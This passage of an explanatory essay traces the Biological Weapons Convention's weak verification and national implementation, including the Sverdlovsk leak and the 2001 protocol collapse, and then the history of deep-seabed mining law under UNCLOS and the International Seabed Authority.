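The Soviet Union began to expand its weapons programme about a year after it signed the convention. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Its scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and its factories were equipped to produce pathogens by the tonne in wartime. Biopreparat and the defence ministry's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people at the programme's height. The programme stayed secret for years, although American intelligence agencies suspected it.

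In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. People in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax near a military laboratory called Compound 19. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet officials reported 96 cases and 66 deaths and blamed contaminated meat. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

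In March 1980, during the parties' first review conference, the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and Moscow repeated its claim that tainted meat was the cause. Consultation under Article V could not settle the matter if one side lied, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to defend their account, and some American scientists found it plausible.

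One of them was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce the weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to check. They interviewed survivors and victims' families, visited graves, and mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April 1979. Their study, published in *Science* in 1994, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the city limit. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Meat from a market could hardly have produced this pattern. Russian pathologists who had secretly kept their autopsy material also found that the victims had inhaled the spores. A later paper, *Syndromic Surveillance for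 Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, reports 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths in 43 days, from a release that may have been only several milligrams.

By then defectors had described the whole programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. That April President Yeltsin ordered an end to the work, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia then declared to the other parties that it had inherited an offensive programme, which it said had run until March 1992.

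In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to each other. British and American teams visited former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited drug company sites in both countries. The visits then stopped. The three governments could not agree on rules for military laboratories, which Britain and the United States most wanted to see, and the Russians suspected that the drug companies were hiding something. The talks had ended by about 1996, and Russia has never let foreigners inspect its main military biological laboratories.

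It is hard to blame any of this on a lack of domestic capacity. The Soviet government had the authority, the agencies and some of the best microbiologists in the world, and it used them to break the treaty. A Soviet criminal law against biological weapons would have changed little, because the officials enforcing it would have answered to the leaders who had ordered the programme. Regulating biological research at home before signing the treaty would not have helped either, because the government would still have wanted the weapons.

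Capacity may still matter, if it includes the ability of one part of a state to check another. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin in a Washington laboratory despite Nixon's order, and the government had to account for it in public hearings. South Africa joined the convention in 1975 but ran a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, from 1981 until the 1990s. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission took testimony on the project in 1998. In the Soviet Union no committee, court or newspaper could ask such questions, and according to Alibek, officers assured the scientists that the Americans were cheating too.

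But a treaty cannot easily give a country an independent parliament, and South Africa's commission came only after the government that ran the project had fallen. The Soviet case is much more useful as evidence about verification than about whether international or national rules should come first. It also shows a limit of any implementing law, which can reach companies, universities and criminals but not a government that exempts itself in order to cheat.

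### Declarations that nobody checks

The parties first tried to strengthen the ban in 1986, when they agreed to exchange data every year. The forms they use for this, which governments call confidence-building measures, originally covered four subjects, including high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 the parties added national biodefence programmes, past weapons programmes, vaccine factories and relevant laws. They last revised the forms in 2011.

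Fewer than one hundred parties filed forms in any year before 2023, when 106 did, according to the analyst Richard Guthrie's meeting report, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025). The number rose to 113 in 2024, about 60 per cent of the parties. By 12 September 2025 the support unit had received 108 forms for that year and expected a new record.

States agreed at a conference to submit the forms, as a political commitment outside the treaty, and nobody audits them. The Soviet Union took part from the start, while Biopreparat was still operating. The United States also left activities off its forms. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could build one, and that the CIA had made and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomb. American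 officials said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. They may well have been, but other governments learned of them from a newspaper. Guthrie notes broad agreement that the forms lack the detail to show whether a state is complying. They are more useful inside governments, because filling one in forces health and defence ministries to find out what each other's laboratories do.

*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes three layers of compliance measures: the treaty's binding duties, political commitments such as the yearly forms, and voluntary steps. There is no verification layer, so each state has had to judge the others' compliance with its own resources, which favours the few countries with large intelligence services.

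### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties tried to build the fourth layer in the 1990s. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. In 1992 and 1993 the experts examined 21 possible measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, satellite pictures and declarations. Others required people on site to interview staff, audit records or take samples. The experts concluded that no single measure could settle whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could give useful information. For example, a sample is more informative when an inspector can compare it with the laboratory's declared work and purchasing records.

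A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. The drafts grew very long. A 1997 draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) would have required each state to send a first declaration to a future organization, perhaps within 60 days, but the deadline and even the word "verification" were still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Delegations also argued over whether to define the terms in Article I. Some said that inspectors would need definitions, while others feared that a definition would in effect change the convention without a formal amendment. A narrow definition could also have created loopholes in a ban based on purpose.

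In March 2001 the group's chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a complete text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence work, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organization would have visited some randomly chosen declared sites, asked for explanations, and investigated suspected breaches and suspicious outbreaks.

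On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, rejected the protocol. He argued that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country set on having the weapons. Thousands of ordinary plants had equipment suited to making them, and a cheater could leave a secret site off its declaration. Visits could also expose American biodefence secrets and drug companies' confidential processes. The United States also worried about its export controls, which several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen. Mahley added that redrafting would not help, because the approach itself was wrong.

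Defenders of the protocol replied that it was meant to make cheating harder and give other governments grounds for questions, not to provide certainty. An undeclared plant would itself have been a breach, so a defector or a satellite could have exposed a violation without anyone having to prove what the plant was for. A team with the right to investigate outbreaks might have reached Sverdlovsk in 1979 while the hospital records still existed. As for trade secrets, drug companies already admitted government safety inspectors, and the draft let hosts limit what visitors saw.

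Iraq is the best test of these arguments, because UN inspectors worked there after the 1991 Gulf War with far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone. Iraq had signed the convention but ratified it only in 1991. For four years it denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors then traced orders for about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. Faced with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and after a senior official defected in August it admitted that it had put them into bombs and missiles. Inspectors could therefore find a hidden programme, but they needed years, import records, and the powers that come with a military defeat, and the protocol would have provided much less of each.

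*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the convention with treaties that have inspectors and concludes that the lack of verification has undermined it. That conclusion fits the Soviet breach, but it is less informative about whether the 2001 text would have fixed the problem. The American critics had a point about small secret sites, but a weaker case for offering nothing binding in place of the text. The consensus rule let one government end six years of negotiation, though China, Iran and others also objected to the text, so it might have stalled anyway. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year because they could agree on nothing else.

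### Fifteen years to a criminal law

Article IV needed no protocol, and a few countries carried it out promptly. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974 and Australia passed a similar act in 1976, both before ratifying. Dualist countries like these usually change their law first so that they are not in breach when the treaty binds them.

The United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, the year it entered into force, but did not change its criminal law at the time. In the 1980s the Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group worried about genetic engineering, took up the issue, and Francis Boyle, a law professor in Illinois, drafted a bill for it. Congress passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act in 1990. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as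 a weapon.

Prosecutors found a gap in the law in 1995, after Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Owning plague bacteria was legal, and the 1990 act required proof that Harris wanted them as a weapon, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misleading the supplier about his laboratory. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on the transfer of dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001, it also restricted possession, and in 2002 it required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to register.

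American law took about 27 years after ratification to reach roughly what Article IV seems to require. It changed in steps, each after someone had shown a gap in the existing law. The drafters of the 1990 act took their list of prohibited acts from the treaty, while most of the votes for later changes came from fear of terrorism. As with launch licences, the treaty influenced the law's contents more than its date. The delay mattered more here because someone could steal a pathogen from a laboratory or hospital in almost any country.

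Legislation did not prevent a biological attack in Japan, which passed a law making it a crime to produce biological weapons when it ratified the convention in 1982. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect with trained scientists among its members, tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax in its laboratories. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in eastern Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, but officials did not find the cause. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the sect had used a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. The sect also made nerve gas, which killed at least thirteen people on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

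Japan had the law and the scientists, but no agency was looking for this crime, and the police were wary of investigating a registered religion. The sect failed with anthrax more because of its own mistakes than because of anything the Japanese state had done under Article IV.

### Resolution 1540

After the protocol collapsed, the parties turned to national law, partly because it was one of the few subjects on which the United States would still work with them. When the suspended conference resumed in 2002, they agreed to meet every year from 2003 to discuss, among other things, "the enactment of penal legislation" (Pearson and Sims 2003, *National Measures to Implement the Prohibitions in the BTWC*), but they did not agree to adopt such legislation.

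The Security Council went further on 28 April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, some months after the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the motive to American fears of mass-casualty terrorism after 2001. The resolution requires every UN member to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" over the relevant materials, including controls on exports.

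This went beyond Article IV in three ways. It covered countries outside the convention, such as Israel, because Council decisions of this kind bind all members. It explicitly required laws and their enforcement, where Article IV requires "any necessary measures". It also created a committee to which states must report. Some governments objected that fifteen states, five of them with a veto, were legislating for the other 176. India and Pakistan, among others, preferred a treaty they could negotiate. The objection has some merit, although a negotiated treaty with the same duties might have taken ten years and left out the countries of most concern.

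The resolution seems to have led to more national laws against biological weapons. de Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, found a clear increase over 18 years in criminal laws on biological weapons, which coincides with the resolution. The increase also coincides with a wave of counter-terrorism legislation after the attacks of September 2001 and with years of drafting help from outside organizations, so the resolution probably explains only part of it.

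States have done better at reporting than at legislating. By March 2023, 185 states had sent the 1540 Committee a first report and eight had not, while only 38 had drawn up voluntary action plans. At its 2022 review, the committee had recorded 61 per cent of the possible measures across all countries for nuclear weapons, 58 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for biological weapons, according to *Remarks by Daniel Feakes, Chief, BWC Implementation Support Unit* (Feakes, 2022). The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

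The 50 per cent is a share of expected measures, not of countries. A government could forbid biological weapons in its criminal code and still have no rule on who may keep anthrax. The count includes rules that exist on paper, whether or not anyone enforces them. Half of the expected measures were still missing after 47 years of Article IV and 18 years of Resolution 1540. Biological weapons came last of the three weapon types, as one would expect of the only type without inspectors to press governments for paperwork.

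VERTIC, a London group that also works on verification, is one of the organizations that help draft such laws. In a statement to the parties, VERTIC (2012) used recent experiments on the H5N1 bird flu virus to explain what the laws are for. Scientists in the Netherlands and the United States had made the virus spread between ferrets through the air. The Dutch government told the lead researcher in Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier, to apply for an export licence before sending the paper to an American journal, and granted the licence in April 2012. People still disagree about whether export law should apply to scientific papers, but the government could consider the case before the paper was sent only because it had an export law.

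### The convention in December 2026

The convention had 189 parties in 2025. Its secretariat is the Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created in 2006. The unit had three posts until the 2022 review conference added a fourth, which expires in 2027 unless the parties renew it. It organizes meetings, collects the yearly forms and helps governments that ask, but it has no authority to inspect anything. The treaty on chemical weapons, by contrast, has a permanent organization with its own inspectors.

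The complaints procedure in Article VI was first used in 2022, according to UNODA. Russia alleged that the United States was helping Ukraine to run military biological laboratories, which both governments denied. Russia called a formal consultative meeting under Article V, only the second ever, and then took its complaint to the Security Council. The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022) records the vote of 2 November on Russia's proposal for an investigation, with two states in favour, three against and ten abstaining. Most members evidently found the charge unconvincing, but the convention had no neutral experts to examine it and report their findings, and the vote did not settle the dispute.

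Weeks later, the review conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. Its seven topics included verification, national laws and scientific advances, and it had four years to agree recommendations by consensus. The group was the first opportunity to address verification since 2001. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

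The group had hoped to finish before the end of 2025, but when its December session closed that year, it had agreed on about half of its draft report (CBW Events, 2025). At the annual meeting of all the parties that followed, they could not adopt a programme of work or rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025), and the meeting, planned for three days, closed after one. Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the two previous years, and none of the dozen or so delegations that took the floor openly supported it (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). On the same day, American officials held a side event on President Trump's proposal to use AI in verifying compliance with the convention, but many parts of the plan were still unsettled.

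The working group did better at its August 2026 session. By the end, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had completed the section on the yearly declarations and almost all of the passage on what future verification talks should cover. They had also settled how to fill seats on a new committee that would review scientific developments.

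The percentage overstates the progress, because the remaining text contains the hardest questions. In the oldest dispute, developing countries want fewer restrictions on exports of biological equipment and materials, as they say the convention promises them, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group, lists these controls among the deeply contested points. Delegates also disagreed on whether the new bodies should decide by consensus, what powers the annual meeting should have, and who may pay into a fund for technical help. The United States objected to donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the EU, and raised questions about the phrase "legally binding" in the verification text. Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions,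 according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and the week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more fully on the convention.

All the agreement so far is provisional, because under usual diplomatic practice a state may drop a paragraph it has accepted if the report as a whole fails. Bencini warned in August that the process could collapse and return the parties to where they stood in 2021. Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

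The draft does little about national laws. Its section on them was the shortest in the 2025 text, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025). Under the October 2025 version, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), parties "should be encouraged" to strengthen and update their laws. It sets no minimum content for those laws, no deadline and no review. It would raise the support unit's staff from four to seven, which would help countries that want to legislate with drafting.

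The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider its report in 2027. The October 2025 draft contains no verification system. It recommends that another open-ended group, also working by consensus, develop one and report to the following review conference, due in 2032, sixty years after the convention opened for signature.

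## The deep seabed since 1970: a mining regime written before there was mining

The states that wrote the rules for mining the deep seabed went much further than the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, who have failed for half a century to agree on inspectors. Before anyone had opened a mine on the deep seabed, they created an agency with the power to approve or refuse every mine, planned a mining company for it to run, and capped how much nickel the mines could produce. As of December 2026, there is still no commercial mine on the deep seabed.

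Interest in deep-seabed mining centres on polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of ore on the ocean floor four to six kilometres down that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Most of the interest today is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. A British expedition on HMS Challenger found the first nodules in 1873, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In 1965 the American engineer John Mero published a book arguing that companies could soon mine nodules at a profit, and diplomats took the forecast seriously.

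### The common heritage

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that the few countries able to reach the ocean floor might divide it among themselves and put weapons on it. He proposed that states treat the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind. Under his proposal, no state could own it, and an international body would manage it for the benefit of all countries, especially poor ones.

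In December 1969 the General Assembly called on states and companies not to exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and most industrial countries voted against. A year later the Assembly adopted a Declaration of Principles that called this area the common heritage of mankind. The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favor.

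The declaration did not have the binding force of a treaty, and it left the regime itself to "an international treaty of a universal character, generally agreed upon". Developing countries later used the declaration to invoke the principle of common heritage, while industrial countries used it to argue that a treaty they rejected was not generally agreed upon.

The treaty negotiations ran from 1973 to 1982. Developing countries wanted an international authority to do all the mining, while industrial countries wanted one that would do little more than register claims. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, offered a compromise under which companies and an international enterprise would mine side by side, and the rich countries would help the enterprise get started.

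The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in December 1982, put this compromise in Part XI. The Convention calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and makes its minerals the common heritage of mankind, a phrase the Moon Agreement had also used. No state may claim any part of the Area, and states must share the financial benefits of mining fairly. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, controls mining on behalf of all parties to the Convention. Every party is automatically a member.

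The ISA's own mining company is called the Enterprise. To give it somewhere to mine, the negotiators adapted the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. A company applying for a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal estimated value. The ISA then chose which half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company got the other.

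The Enterprise also needed money and machinery. The parties had to lend it the cost of its first mine or guarantee loans to cover it. A company with an ISA contract had to offer the Enterprise its mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market. Industrial countries objected to this clause more than to almost any other because it could force a firm to sell its technology to a competitor.

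Limits on production were meant to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Canada, Zambia and Zaire. For 25 years, the ceiling on nickel from the Area was to be based on a trend line fitted to world nickel consumption. It would equal the growth in consumption over the five years before commercial mining began, plus 60 per cent of any growth after that. If consumption rose by 20,000 tonnes a year, the ceiling would start at 100,000 tonnes and rise by 12,000 tonnes a year. The rules reserved the first 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise.

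Part XI included a formula for nickel, even though its drafters knew no more about seabed mining than the Outer Space Treaty's drafters had known about private satellites. The sceptical account of early rules would predict a text as vague as that treaty. The drafters based the formula on the expectation that demand for metals would keep growing quickly and that mining was a few years away, and both assumptions soon proved wrong. Space lawyers could later fit licensing laws around the word "authorization", but nobody could adapt the nickel formula in the same way, so states had to either apply it or replace it.

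### National laws before the treaty

Several industrial countries moved ahead before the negotiations ended. Consortia of American, European and Japanese companies had spent heavily on exploration in the 1970s, and in 1978 one of them raised several hundred tonnes of nodules in a test. The decade's best-known mining ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, was really meant to lift a sunken Soviet submarine, and the CIA used mining as a cover story. That story probably still helped persuade people that mining was close.

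The companies wanted legal security before investing more, and Congress provided some in June 1980 with the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. Under the Act, American companies need a licence to explore the international seabed for nodules and a permit to mine them commercially. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for oceans and weather, issues both. Congress disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and treated mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing.

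Congress also expected a treaty to replace parts of this system. It barred commercial mining before 1988 to leave time for a treaty, and it taxed miners to raise money that could go towards US contributions under one. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from an American conservation group, describes the Act as an interim measure, and the statute supports that description.

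West Germany passed a similar law in August 1980, followed by Britain and France in 1981, and the Soviet Union issued a decree in April 1982. The title of Britain's act included the words "Temporary Provisions". Japan passed its law in July 1982, after the conference had adopted the Convention but before any state had signed it. The American, German and British laws let governments recognize each other's licences, so a group of industrial states could in principle have run a seabed regime among themselves.

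The order was therefore mixed. A non-binding international principle came first, in 1970, followed by national licensing laws between 1980 and 1982, and finally a binding treaty. By the strict definition, the industrial countries made national rules first, but they wrote those laws with the coming treaty in mind, and most of the laws were provisional by their own terms.

These laws also strengthened the industrial countries' position in the negotiations, because they showed that mining could go ahead without a treaty. President Reagan ordered a review of the draft in 1981 and asked for changes to the terms on technology, production and voting, but got few of them. The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela against. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among the 17 countries that abstained. Reagan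 announced in July that the United States would not sign.

NOAA issued exploration licences in 1984. Two of them, now held by Lockheed Martin, are still in force, according to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*. But metal prices had fallen and mines on land could meet demand, so the consortia stopped spending despite having gained legal security.

### How states rewrote Part XI in 1994

By the early 1990s, the Convention was approaching the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, almost all from developing countries. If nothing changed, it would enter into force without most of the countries that had the money to run the ISA or the companies to mine under it. The idea of a state-run world mining company had also lost much of its appeal as the Soviet bloc collapsed.

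In July 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks on the industrial countries' objections. The talks produced the 1994 Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the Convention entered into force. Although its official title refers to the "implementation" of Part XI, the Agreement changed much of that part. Where the two texts conflict, the Agreement prevails. Any state that has joined the Convention since the Agreement was adopted has accepted both.

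| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the Enterprise | States pay for or guarantee its first mine | No such duty; the Enterprise starts through joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must offer theirs to the Enterprise if the market cannot supply it | The Enterprise buys on the market or through joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling; trade rules and limits on subsidies apply |
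| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | The ISA sets a fee, due only from commercial production |
| Changes to the system | After a review, three quarters of the parties could impose changes on the rest | This power no longer applies |
| Votes in the 36-member Council | Large majorities, with consensus on some matters | A majority of any one interest group can also block a decision |

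The Council, the ISA's executive body, reserves seats for groups of states with particular interests, including four for large consumers of the metals and four for the countries that have invested most in seabed mining. Any three of the four consumer states can together block a decision. The Agreement also guaranteed the United States a consumer seat, if it joined, by reserving one for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect.

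Refusing a mine also became difficult. If the ISA's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, recommends a company's plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

The rewriting brought in most industrial countries. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. By July 2026 the ISA had more than 170 members. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement the day after its adoption and was a provisional member of the ISA until 1998. But the Senate has never voted on joining the Convention, though its Foreign Relations Committee backed joining in 2004 and 2007.

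The industrial countries got nearly everything Reagan had asked for, and developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved sites and the promise to share revenue. This was an unusually complete rewriting of a treaty, and it was fairly easy because there were no mines, so no companies or workers depended on the old rules. Rules written early may be easier to correct as well as easier to agree on, provided the activity has still not begun. The Enterprise, the most ambitious part of the original plan, was still in development in August 2026, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), a commentary from the Research Institute for Sustainability, a German institute that follows the ISA talks.

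### A company needs a state behind it

A private company needs a state sponsor to get an ISA contract. The sponsor must be a party to the Convention, and the company must have that state's nationality or be under the effective control of the state or its nationals. The ISA supervises the company under the contract, while the sponsoring state is responsible for ensuring, through its own law, that the company complies with the Convention and the contract. Sponsorship resembles a state's duty to supervise private space activities, except that an international agency also supervises the company, and the state is not automatically at fault when the company breaks the rules.

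How much a sponsoring state must do became a practical question in 2008, when two companies applied to explore reserved sites in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Nauru, an island state of roughly 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Both companies had links to Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian firm. Nauru's government then realized that an accident on the seabed could cost more than the country could afford. The applications went on hold, and in 2010 the ISA's Council asked for a legal opinion, as Nauru had proposed.

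The request went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. In a unanimous advisory opinion on 1 February 2011, the judges distinguished between two kinds of duty. The sponsoring state has a duty of "due diligence" over its company, meaning it must make serious efforts to ensure that the company complies but does not guarantee the result. It also has duties of its own, such as applying a precautionary approach, requiring an environmental impact assessment, and making sure that victims of damage can claim compensation in its courts.

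The judges held that a state is liable only if it failed in one of its own duties and that failure caused damage. If the state met its duties but the company caused harm it cannot fully pay for, the state does not have to cover the rest. The judges acknowledged that some damage could then go uncompensated, and suggested a trust fund to cover it.

The judges also spelled out what a sponsoring state needs at home:

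- laws, regulations and administrative measures, because a contract between the state and the company is not enough;
- a way to enforce them and to supervise the company actively, in coordination with the ISA;
- standards no less strict than the ISA's own rules;
- measures that stay in force for as long as the ISA contract lasts, which the state keeps under review.

A state may sponsor a company before it has such laws, since the judges held that they are not a condition for the company's contract. But a state without them is failing in its duty of due diligence and cannot claim exemption from liability. The judges generally held developing countries to the same standards as other states, reasoning that companies would otherwise set up in the countries with the weakest rules. They warned against "sponsoring States of convenience", by analogy with ships that fly a flag of convenience. Only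 the precautionary approach may vary somewhat with a country's means.

An international agency and a court specified the domestic capacity governments needed for seabed mining before any mining had taken place. No court has told governments in comparable detail what the space treaty's "authorization" requires, or which measures are "necessary" under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention.

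### What Nauru and Tonga built

NORI, sponsored by Nauru, signed its contract with the ISA in July 2011, and Nauru passed its International Seabed Minerals Act in 2015. TOML, sponsored by Tonga, signed in January 2012, and Tonga passed its Seabed Minerals Act in 2014. Each law came about nineteen years after the country joined the Convention and two to four years after its company started work. Under the 2011 opinion, both countries were exposed to liability in the meantime, although exploration is much less likely than mining to cause serious damage.

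The laws follow the opinion closely. Each country set up a seabed minerals authority that vets companies, issues sponsorship certificates and can inspect operations. Sponsored companies must obey the ISA's rules and protect the state against claims. Both governments had help drafting their laws. A project of the Pacific islands' regional organization, with money from the European Union, gave its members legal and technical help, much as VERTIC and the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit help countries with criminal laws.

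Other sponsors legislated in the same years, including Belgium in 2013, Singapore in 2015 and China in 2016, and Britain revised its 1981 act in 2014. In several of these cases a national company had just obtained an ISA contract, so the timing does not prove that the opinion was the cause. China's law is stronger evidence of the opinion's influence, because its contractor had held an exploration contract since 2001 and the law came five years after the opinion. Together, these laws support the hopeful account of early rules better than the space laws do. Governments wrote them to match an international standard before any mining had started, and had a legal incentive to do so because the laws protected them from liability.

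It is unclear whether Nauru could apply its law to a working mine. Its officials would have to judge the effects of machines more than four kilometres down, largely from data that the mining company collects, while the government earns money from the company's production. NORI and TOML now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm formerly called DeepGreen. A subsidiary may have few assets of its own, and the parent company that makes the decisions is outside the sponsor's jurisdiction. In March 2026 the ISA's members still disagreed about whether parent companies should have to accept liability, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and in July the Netherlands wanted a standard on "effective control" in place before the ISA considers any mining application.

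### The two-year rule

The ISA adopted rules for exploring for nodules in 2000 and for two other kinds of ore in 2010 and 2012, but it has never finished the exploitation code, the rules for mining itself. The negotiators of the 1994 Agreement had foreseen that the ISA might stall, and at the industrial countries' insistence they included a remedy, the two-year rule. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract may ask the Council to finish the code within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and a company applies, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the Convention and whatever rules exist.

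Nauru invoked this rule on NORI's behalf in June 2021, and its request took effect on 9 July. Rich countries had wanted the rule as protection against the developing majority, but one of the smallest developing countries used it, acting with a Canadian company. Nauru's government argued that the ISA had already had enough time and that the world needed metals for batteries.

The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without a code, and members disagreed about what the rule then required. Supporters of mining read "shall" as applying to both verbs, so the Council must approve an application that meets the Convention's requirements. Opponents replied that it makes no sense to "consider" a plan without being able to refuse it, and that the Council could not meet its duty to protect the marine environment without environmental standards. The Council never settled the point, but it stated that commercial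 mining should not begin without rules and set a new target of 2025. No state has yet sponsored a mining application, so the rule is untested.

The Council also missed the 2025 target. In July 2025 it finished a line-by-line reading of the draft's 107 regulations (Bottollier-Depois, AFP, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*, 2025). The text still had many square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed (IISD, *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code*, 2025).

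The Council met again from 13 to 24 July 2026, working from a third version of the consolidated text. Delegates made progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies, but they still did not adopt the code, and negotiations will continue into 2027. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council also extended a contested exploration contract at this session.

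Some of the delay is procedural, because the Council can adopt the code only by consensus. But the debate has also changed since 1982. Part XI's negotiators assumed that mining was desirable and argued mainly about who would profit. Biologists have since found many species on and around the nodules, most of them new to science, and the nodules take millions of years to form. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A member that wants no mining has little reason to help finish the rules that would permit it. China and others have criticized the delay or resisted adding new conditions.

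The delay has begun to weaken the work meant to inform the rules. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission told the July 2026 session that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and that they blamed the lack of a code. The contractors collect much of the environmental data on their own sites.

### The American permits

The Metals Company had planned to apply to the ISA in June 2025. In late March, as the Council's spring session was ending, it announced that its American subsidiary would instead apply to NOAA under the 1980 Act. The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, answered that "any unilateral action" on deep-sea mining would violate international law.

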